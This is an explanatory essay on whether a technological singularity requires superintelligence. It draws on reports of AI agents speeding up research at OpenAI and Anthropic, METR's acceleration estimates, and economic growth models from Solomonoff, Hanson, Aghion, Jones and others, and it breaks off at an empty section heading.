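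Three hours of an agent's time may be worth much less than three hours of a researcher's, though. Somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the start of 2025, but OpenAI also had much more computing power.

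Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a different measure the same month. By its count, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and humans still supervised the work that Claude led.

OpenAI later updated its figures in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

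This is a jagged capability profile within AI research itself, so average success rates are a poor guide to how fast the research moves overall. If agents improve until monitoring takes researchers almost no time, researchers will spend more of their time on whatever agents still do badly. OpenAI expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In the later survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Researchers clearly value the agents, but their answers don't measure how much faster the models are improving.

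### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It is the best public evidence so far on whether the loop has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

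METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

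The result also depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different treatments of the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

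Unreleased models make a big difference to how fast AI progress appears. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The newer models make that reading harder to defend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they also explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5.

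### Is AI the cause?

AI progress can speed up even if people do all the research, for example because of a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, the simplest reading is that AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that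 Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity doesn't measure how fast the whole company moves. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. If the figure of 12 were accurate, the gap between 12 and 2 would suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere cancel most of the individual gains, as the compute objection predicts.

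The benchmark figure could be too high or too low. According to Infobae, METR gives two reasons it may be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison. The figure could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

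Outsiders can't check most of this, and the 80% figure in particular rests largely on METR's judgement. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster.

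### A faster pace and a runaway loop

METR's central estimates, if correct, are consistent with a weak form of recursive self-improvement, but they don't show that an intelligence explosion has started. Better tools could raise the pace of progress once without making it keep rising. METR compares one growth rate before October 2025 with one after it, which isn't enough to tell whether the rate will continue to increase. The estimates also don't give a value for r, because the model assumes full automation, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them.

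METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result. The finding is also a weak test of the compute objection, which concerns what happens when research labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't, because Anthropic was using more computing power throughout.

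The companies have also set thresholds for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has one at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

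On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this conclusion on its rate of progress and what it expected from *future* models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the announcement is partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

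OpenAI uses a different scale. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined "High" as help equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", required either fully automated AI research or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. On those definitions, a "High" model speeds up human researchers, and the r model starts to apply only at "Critical".

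## Can there be a singularity without superintelligence?

Fully automated research needs AI systems that can replace human researchers, but they may not have to surpass them. Machines no more intelligent than people might therefore start runaway progress, and perhaps sustain it throughout. Whether that would count as a singularity depends partly on the role superintelligence plays in an author's account of it.

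Good and Vinge put superintelligence at the start, as the cause of the runaway process. Bostrom and Chalmers start with human-level AI, and the process eventually produces superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) include that result in their definition of the "technological singularity," a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond biological humanity as a whole.

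ASI is a prerequisite for the singularity if it is the cause, but not if it is the product, since the singularity would then be under way before any ASI existed. But under Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, a process that stalled halfway wouldn't qualify as a singularity, so people living through the early stages couldn't yet know whether they were in one.

Other definitions don't mention superintelligence. In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, Nordhaus (2015) used "Singularity" for a boundary after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply, and he set no minimum level of intelligence for the machines. His tests suggested that this boundary wasn't near, but they are more than a decade old.

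| Sense of "singularity" | Role of ASI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, in Good's version | Cause | The machine that starts it already surpasses every human |
| Intelligence explosion, in Chalmers's version | Product | Human-level AI starts it |
| Chain of events from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity | Product and part of the definition | A chain that stops earlier doesn't count |
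| Emergence of superhuman intelligence | Part of the definition | The emergence is the singularity, though the intelligence needn't be artificial |
| Prediction horizon | Cause, but disputed | Minds beyond ours might be the only thing that defeats prediction |
| Break in human affairs | Not needed | Any deep enough change would do |
| Accelerating change | Not needed | Growth rates can rise without it, though Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 lies well beyond ASI |
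| Self-improving technology | Not needed | Better tools can help people make better tools |
| Phase transition or new era of growth | Not needed | Farming and industry began without it |
| Complexity disaster | Not needed | Growing interconnection is enough |
| Inflexion point | Not needed | Growth only has to stop speeding up |
| Infinite growth | Not needed in the equations | The growing quantity can be a number of workers |

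### The argument from unpredictability

The argument that a singularity requires ASI rests mainly on the prediction horizon. Given enough time, a good historian can explain the Industrial Revolution, because people with minds like hers made every decision in it. The same would be true of a revolution run by human-level machines. They might fit a century of invention into five years, but one clever person could have thought of each invention and another could understand it. On this view, a true prediction horizon requires superhuman minds, because only they could act for reasons that no human would ever grasp.

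Vinge also gave a reason to expect machines to spend little time at the human level. He thought developing the software would involve many false starts, so hardware would be substantially more powerful than a human brain before a self-aware machine arrived. The first human-equivalent program might then run faster than a human almost immediately.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "in any amount of time", because forecasters don't have unlimited time. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed some of the previous century's novelties, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers. He asked readers to imagine that all of them had arrived in a single year, which is roughly the "future shock" he expected from a scientific community a hundred times as large as the existing one. A person could understand any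 one of these novelties, but doing so might take years, so nobody could keep up with all of them.

One of Vinge's own examples also involves a problem caused by too much technology, whoever invented it. He expected the dilemma of science-fiction writers to spread to other creative work, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

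How fast change seems also depends on the observer. Genewein and colleagues mention a speculation about minds in a simulated world that keeps speeding up. As these minds approached the singularity, they might notice only that the physical world seemed to slow down.

Solomonoff still hoped that intelligent machines would explain new technologies and predict the results of social action better than people do. But some limits would remain. For example, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, however intelligent the forecaster is. If a trusted machine publicly predicts that a bank will collapse, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

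The argument therefore works for change that humans could *never* understand. It doesn't show that superhuman minds are necessary for forecasts to fail in practice, since rapid change might be enough.

### Solomonoff's research community

In Solomonoff's mathematics, infinite growth requires little extra intelligence. His Milestone E is a machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. Milestone F is a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and Milestone G is a machine with many times that capacity.

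Getting from E to F takes no improvement in intelligence. Solomonoff thought engineers could build ten thousand duplicates of the first machine in about ten years, because computing costs would keep halving every four years or so and the machines would help.

After that he used two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the original human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

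dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = a c

The first equation says that money adds researchers faster when computing is cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set a at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. A community twice as large would double it every two. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

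The c² makes growth hyperbolic. If R is 0.1, the community is twice its original size after 5.3 years, ten times after 9.8 and a hundred times after 10.9, and its size reaches infinity at about 11 years.

Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and settled for a hundredfold increase. He also warned that the model works only if computing costs keep falling, which would eventually require technologies nobody had discovered.

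The equations don't require any member of the community to surpass a human, because c measures only research capacity. But Solomonoff expected the machines to exceed human level, and he thought that some of their most critical abilities depended on being much more intelligent than people. He added in an afterthought that two experts in one head are better than two in one room, because they can share everything they know in full detail. A machine with a hundred times the capacity of one scientist might therefore do much more work than a hundred scientists.

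### Hanson's eras of growth

Economic history provides a different kind of case, because growth has jumped before without a superhuman mind. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits three eras to world output, and the table shows how large the jumps between them were.

| Era | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
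| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time is shorter than the roughly 15 years world output was actually taking to double, because Hanson's model treats the change from farming to industry as unfinished. If the next era brings a speed-up similar to one in the table, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

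That forecast is very precise for so little evidence. Industry had produced as many doublings as farming by 1976 and as many as hunting by 1996, so by one of Hanson's own comparisons the next era should already have begun. The early figures are also rough guesses. A contributor to the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* says the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may not improve on verbal argument. Still, Hanson's model of successive eras had an average error of only 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single hyperbola, which predicted infinite output in 2004.

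The past jumps are better evidence than the forecast. Ordinary human brains produced both farming and industry, and Hanson is willing to call each transition a singularity. In the phase-transition sense, then, singularities have already happened without superintelligence.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that improving one sector wouldn't be enough to cause another jump. Cheap manufacturing, for example, would affect less than a tenth of the American economy. Human labour is different because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. His candidate for causing the jump is whole brain emulation. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

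Hanson compares the automation of jobs to a rising sea. So far the water has covered the jobs near the shore, which has raised the value of the work people still do. Emulations would have roughly the same strengths as people, so most of the remaining jobs would be at about the same height, and a small further rise would cover nearly all of them.

Hanson gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make workers much faster than parents can raise them. The cost of those workers would fall as fast as computing costs, which have long fallen faster than the economy has grown. And a growing economy would use and study computers more, which would improve them faster still. He says explicitly that none of this depends on how quickly machine intelligence rises, and that machines that do most important mental tasks *as well as* people would be enough.

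(The article predicts a doubling time of between a week and a month after a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. Applied to the 15-year doubling time it quotes, that speed-up gives about three weeks to three months. The shorter range fits the 6.3 years in the older paper.)

Hanson's next era would still grow exponentially, with no date at which output becomes infinite. But that would matter very little to anyone living through it if output doubled every two weeks, which is about a 67-million-fold increase in a year.

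### Automated science

Hanson's machines can do nearly every job. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* sets a narrower requirement. PASTA, which can be one system or a collection, has to automate only the human activities that speed up science and technology.

Karnofsky thinks a collection of AIs could form without anybody planning it. Companies might train some AIs to write papers, others to criticise designs or judge whether an idea is original, and then "manager" AIs to divide up the work. Together, these AIs might eventually be able to do all the research work that used to need a person.

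Computers have helped with research for decades without causing explosive growth. Karnofsky argues that this is because people still had to do some of the steps, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit. New ideas would make PASTA systems cheaper and bring in money to build more of them, and those systems would produce more ideas.

Karnofsky thinks PASTA systems could cause explosive progress even if they were only as good as people at making more PASTA systems. They might also modify their own minds and start an intelligence explosion, but his argument doesn't rely on this. It therefore separates runaway technological progress from runaway growth in intelligence, although it assumes that new ideas turn into new machines quickly enough.

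### Why copying human-level workers is enough

Solomonoff, Hanson and Karnofsky all rely on the same change in the economy, which a little algebra makes visible. Let L be the number of workers and A the level of technology, so that output is

Y = A L

Suppose also that workers spend a fixed share of their time on research, and that each adds the same amount k to technology every year:

dA/dt = k L

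The *growth rate* of technology is then kL/A. If L stays constant, this rate falls towards zero as technology advances, because the same number of workers adds the same amount to an ever larger total. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by 1% a year too. Societies can't turn extra wealth directly into more adult workers, so growth depends on the birth rate.

Now replace the people with human-level machines. Owners can use part of the economy's output to make more of them, just as they would invest in lorries or ovens:

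dL/dt = s Y = s A L

Here, s combines the share of output that owners invest with the number of workers that a unit of output buys. Workers are now a form of capital, so research effort grows with output, which in turn grows with research.

Dividing the research equation by the equation for L gives dA/dL = k/(sA). Integrating this shows that, once L is large, technology rises with the square root of the number of workers. Putting that back into the equation for L gives

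dL/dt ∝ L^1.5

The exponent is greater than 1, so growth is hyperbolic.

Suppose A and L both start at 1, with k = 0.02 and s = 0.05. The second column below shows the results with a constant human workforce, and the third shows them with copying allowed.

| Year | Output with a constant human workforce | Output with workers that can be copied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
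| 30 | 1.6 | 36 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 2,800 |

In the third column, output becomes infinite after about 43 years, even though no worker ever becomes more intelligent than a person. The workers have better tools, and there are more of them.

The singularity requires both halves of the loop. If A never improved, copying alone would give steady exponential growth of 5% a year. But the model still produces a singularity when ideas become harder to find. If each worker's yearly contribution to technology halves whenever A doubles, the exponent falls from 1.5 to about 1.33, which is still above 1.

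The model leaves out depreciation, as well as land, energy and everything else that owners can't copy, and it assumes that a new worker's price in terms of output stays constant. It shows that a singularity doesn't mathematically require superhuman intelligence, but real economies could still run into one of the limits the model omits.

### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones work out several versions of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They distinguish a *Type I* growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, from a *Type II* explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, adds two milder possibilities, in which AI slows growth or raises it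 permanently to a new steady rate, as the Industrial Revolution did. Hanson's next era is an example of such a permanent increase.

Type I can follow from automating the production of goods while technology improves at a steady pace of its own. If K is capital, including the machines that do the work, then Y = AK and output grows at the rate

g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of technology, s is now just the share of output invested, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose that g is 2%, s is 20%, δ is 5% and A starts at 0.5. Output grows by 7% a year at first. After 35 years A has doubled and the rate is 17%, and after another 35 it is 37%.

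Type II can follow from automating research:

dA/dt = K A^φ

Here φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. If φ is positive, knowledge helps, and growth in this version of the model reaches infinity. Aghion and colleagues note that a singularity can occur without "an intelligence explosion per se".

It can even occur while people still do some of the work. In another example, machines do a share α of the tasks in producing goods and a share β of the tasks in research. The outcome depends on

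γ = [σ / (1 − α)] × [β / (1 − φ)]

where σ measures how strongly technology raises output. If γ is greater than 1, growth reaches infinity. Suppose that machines do half the tasks in both areas and σ is 1. If φ is 0.5, γ is 2 and there is a singularity. If φ is 0, γ is exactly 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If φ is −1, because each discovery makes the next one harder, γ is only 0.5 and there is no explosion. (Jones's corrected copy of the chapter marks the last step of the published proof as wrong and refers to a correct one by Philip Trammell.)

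This result assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. If it can't, the tasks that still need humans limit growth, and an explosion requires automating every task, including physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore combines human-level AI with dextrous robots. It argues that in the past human labour eventually became the bottleneck, however many machines people built, but that these robots could replace almost all skilled labour.

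*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming complete automation from the start. In its model, machines and people may depend on each other at any given moment, but machines can do a growing range of tasks as data and capital accumulate. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, although growth dies out if capital can't accumulate.

These models require machines that match people at nearly every task, or at a large share of tasks if the ones left to humans are easy to work around. None requires a machine that surpasses the best human at any particular task. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones still expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration.

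### More minds or better ones?

Some models of the software loop also turn out to be about numbers of workers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that recent economic models often measure the computing efficiency of AI, not its intelligence. If C is the stock of computing power and A is efficiency, the amount of AI labour is

L = C A

Doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability on the same chips. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". If r is above 1 in such a model, the number of AI researchers could therefore undergo runaway growth without any of them becoming cleverer.

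*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) draws the same distinction between *efficiency* improvements, which let AI do the same tasks with less computing or data, and *capability* improvements, which let it do new tasks or perform better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) then asks which kind can keep progress accelerating. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest, the most research that L people could achieve, even with unlimited AI labour, is

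L (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times what people could do alone if AI handles half the tasks, and 100 times if it handles 90%. Capability improvements raise this ceiling without adding workers to reach it. Efficiency improvements add workers, as population growth does, and the acceleration in the model doesn't last without these improvements.

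This gives limited support to the view that numbers matter more than brilliance. "Capability" here means the share of tasks that AI can do. An AI that found ideas no human could find would be a different kind of improvement, which the formula doesn't measure.

Ord also identifies an obstacle to literally infinite growth from human-level minds. Every feedback loop takes time to complete, which he calls its *generation time*. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. AI workers that think at human speed can't design and test a successor in a second, however many of them there are. The strict mathematical singularity would therefore need minds that keep getting faster, and these would soon be speed superintelligences in Bostrom's sense. But the looser senses of "singularity" don't require this.

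### Are a million copies already a superintelligence?

A defender of the popular sequence can reply that all these scenarios contain an ASI without naming it. A million fast copies of an AGI, working together, would outperform any human organisation, which is what "collective superintelligence" means. Aghion and colleagues partly agree, saying that their automation examples can also be read as creating superintelligence along the way.

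Genewein and colleagues' definition is a good test because it allows one ASI to consist of millions of instances. Their standard is tens of thousands of experts working on a problem for ten years. If there are 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do 10 million years of work in one year, or 50 times as much in a tenth of the time.

There is therefore more than enough labour, but its quality may not be sufficient. A million AGIs of median human ability wouldn't necessarily solve a problem in quantum physics that 20,000 physicists had failed to solve. The copies would have to be experts or able to become experts, coordinate well, and outperform the human group at virtually *all* tasks, including those that are hard to divide. Sharing memories directly could help, for the reason in Solomonoff's afterthought. So a million copies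 may be an ASI under this definition, but the number alone doesn't guarantee it.

Under a definition based on individual minds, such as Bostrom's from 1998, they are not an ASI. A million human-level intellects don't add up to one that is much smarter than the best human brain. (If each copy also runs much faster than a person, each is weakly superintelligent, but that depends on its speed and not on how many there are.)

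Part of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of "ASI". Two people may expect exactly the same events, but one may say that human-level AI caused a singularity without ASI, while the other says that the copies *were* the ASI.

If a million human-level copies count as an ASI, however, the argument from unpredictability no longer applies automatically. It made ASI a prerequisite for the singularity because people couldn't follow the thoughts of minds beyond their own, but a person could follow the thoughts of any single copy. Someone who accepts the broad definition needs a separate argument that people couldn't understand the collective's work as a whole. That might be true if the copies produced proofs or designs too long for anyone to read, but the definition doesn't establish it.

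The copies also may not form a single system. Hanson's emulations would hold different jobs, work for different owners and compete with one another. Together they would resemble today's economy, which few people would call an intellect, more than a single mind. The growth equations would still apply, since they require only that the copies work and trade about as well as people do.

### What remains after the words are fixed

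Even if everyone reserves "ASI" for systems whose individual minds far exceed the best humans, it is still an open question whether human-level minds could find the ideas that a singularity needs. The models assume that enough ordinary research will keep technology advancing, even if each step is harder than the last. But some advances might require a thought that no human-level mind could have, and extra copies of such minds would then only search the same range of ideas faster. The histories of farming and industry are evidence against such a barrier, but they can't rule out a later one.

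ASI might come before the singularity without being a prerequisite for it. If human-level AI researchers existed in large numbers, some of them would surely work on making AI more intelligent. Ord therefore treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because at every point AI could also do research to raise its own intelligence. The software loop is so much faster than the hardware loops that an ASI might arrive before the economy had accelerated much.

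The singularity could come before superintelligence only if something limited the intelligence of AI systems while copies of them stayed cheap. For example, returns to AI research might diminish too quickly, or governments might ban systems above human level but let companies run as many human-level ones as they could afford.

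## Could superintelligence arrive without a singularity?

Superintelligence could arrive without a singularity if "singularity" means runaway growth in technology or output, because something would still have to turn an ASI's abilities into growth. AI systems' abilities might level off soon after the first ASI, or keep rising while the rest of the world changes slowly. People might also choose to restrict the systems. If "singularity" instead means the emergence of superhuman intelligence, the arrival of ASI would itself be a singularity.

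### Ability levels off

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any ASI.

| Limit | What it means for an ASI |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals can't outrun light, erasing information takes a minimum of energy, and there are maximum speeds for computing and maximum densities for storage |
| Real time | The ASI has to wait for any process it can't simulate precisely enough, such as a disease, an economy or the weather |
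| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some imaginable arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits prediction and control |
| Complexity | Exact answers to some problems take an impractical amount of computing |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution, such as whether any given program will ever stop running |

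Most of these limits are too far above the human level to stop progress just past it. A perfect chess player would have to search a game tree too large for any computer, but chess programs already beat every human by using good approximations. Genewein and colleagues think that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it. We therefore can't tell from the table whether an ASI could cure ageing.

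Incomplete information could limit a superintelligence sooner. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster is.

Because growth in finite systems normally bends into an S-curve, it matters how far the ceiling lies above the first ASI. The simplest equation for such a curve is

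dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M)

where x is the ability of AI systems on some scale and M is the ceiling. Suppose that x would double every year if there were no ceiling. If the first ASI arrives at 80% of the ceiling, later systems can be only 25% better. If it arrives at 1%, progress keeps gathering speed for another 6.6 years, and later systems can be almost a hundred times better. At that early stage the growth rate is only 1% lower than it would be without a ceiling, so measurements would hardly show where the bend will come.

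If AI progress stopped just above ASI, that would be an odd coincidence unless the limit were tied to human abilities. One possible link is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, individual AIs might stay near the human level, though millions of fast copies could still form a collective ASI. New concepts would then arrive only as fast as experiments allowed. But the comparison is a little unfair, because people before Newton couldn't have reasoned their way to general relativity either without centuries of new measurements.

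Progress might also stall near the human level because nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of *general* intelligence beyond the level of human experts. This problem seems less serious in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in politics, so ability might level off in some fields but not others.

Runaway growth could still occur if AI ability reached an early ceiling, because the growth models discussed earlier require only cheap copies of workers with fixed ability. A plateau in ability would therefore end an intelligence explosion, but only obstacles elsewhere in the economy could stop a growth explosion.

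### The world changes slowly

Waiting for experiments can slow other work besides AI research. If developing a drug takes five years of thinking and five years of trials that nobody can hurry, an ASI that did all the thinking instantly would only make the project twice as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this kind of reasoning to Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about how much parallel computing can speed up a program.

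Once thinking is almost free, nearly the whole cost of a new drug is the cost of its trials. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. Their usual example is a string quartet, which still takes four musicians to play, as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now makes far more cloth in an hour. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with cloth. The activities that improve most slowly take up a growing share of spending and increasingly determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

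Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the economy around such "weak links". Every task in it is essential, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. With two tasks and one convenient choice of numbers, their formula becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

where Y is total output and Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of the tasks. If both tasks produce 2, total output is 1. If the first becomes infinite, total output rises only to 2, which is the drug example again.

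Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence supports the idea that better machines achieve little if they keep doing the same jobs. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. That figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

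They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a rate that doubles the economy every 28 years. If the whole economy starts to automate like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

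*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can still reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

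Neither of Jones and Tonetti's simulations starts with an ASI, which limits their relevance here. An ASI can by definition do virtually every cognitive task, so human thinking would no longer be a weak link. The remaining possible weak links are physical work, waiting, and getting permission or cooperation from people.

Physical work is the least convincing of these as a permanent obstacle. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people remain necessary even with unlimited computing if machines can't do some essential physical task at any cost. But the paper assumes such a task exists, and human bodies are evidence that machines could be built to do any physical task humans do. More plausibly, some robots would remain too expensive or scarce for years. An ASI could help design better ones, but factories would still have to build them.

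Waiting is harder to eliminate, but an ASI might reduce it. A good simulation could replace some experiments, and better design could get more from the rest. Suppose only one drug in ten works and each trial takes five years. A laboratory that tests the drugs one after another needs 50 years to try all ten, while an ASI that picked the right drug first would need only five. (If the laboratory could already test all ten at once, the ASI would save money but no time.) Where a system is too complex to simulate and nobody can predict which experiment will work, the original argument still applies.

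### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to transform society over decades, emphasise the need for permission and cooperation. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but were still "normal" technologies in their sense. They argue that AI methods, useful applications and the adoption of those applications each advance on their own timescale. A hospital might have a model that reads scans perfectly but still need a product built around it, new routines for its staff and approval from a regulator.

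Kapoor and Narayanan have continued to defend this view in 2026. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that such "speed limits" make rapid and widespread job losses unlikely. Narayanan's July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, accepts that change may be slow but objects that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. A change spread over 40 years might count as a singularity if the term means a break in human affairs, but probably not under the growth definition.

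Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and their original essay describes a world with advanced AI that isn't superintelligent, so they aren't predicting an ASI without a singularity. Narayanan also says in the keynote that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Their account is good evidence about how organisations adopt tools, but applying it to an ASI therefore requires a further argument.

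An ASI might get around slow organisations. It could design the product, write the application to the regulator and retrain the staff, or its owners could start a new company without the old routines. technologik suspects in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that greater ability removes such barriers less easily than people often assume. That seems right where someone else has the authority to decide. An excellent application doesn't oblige a regulator to approve it quickly, and voters may want a human judge even if the machine is fairer. But these barriers vary between countries and industries, so growth might take off wherever they are weakest.

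### People hold it back

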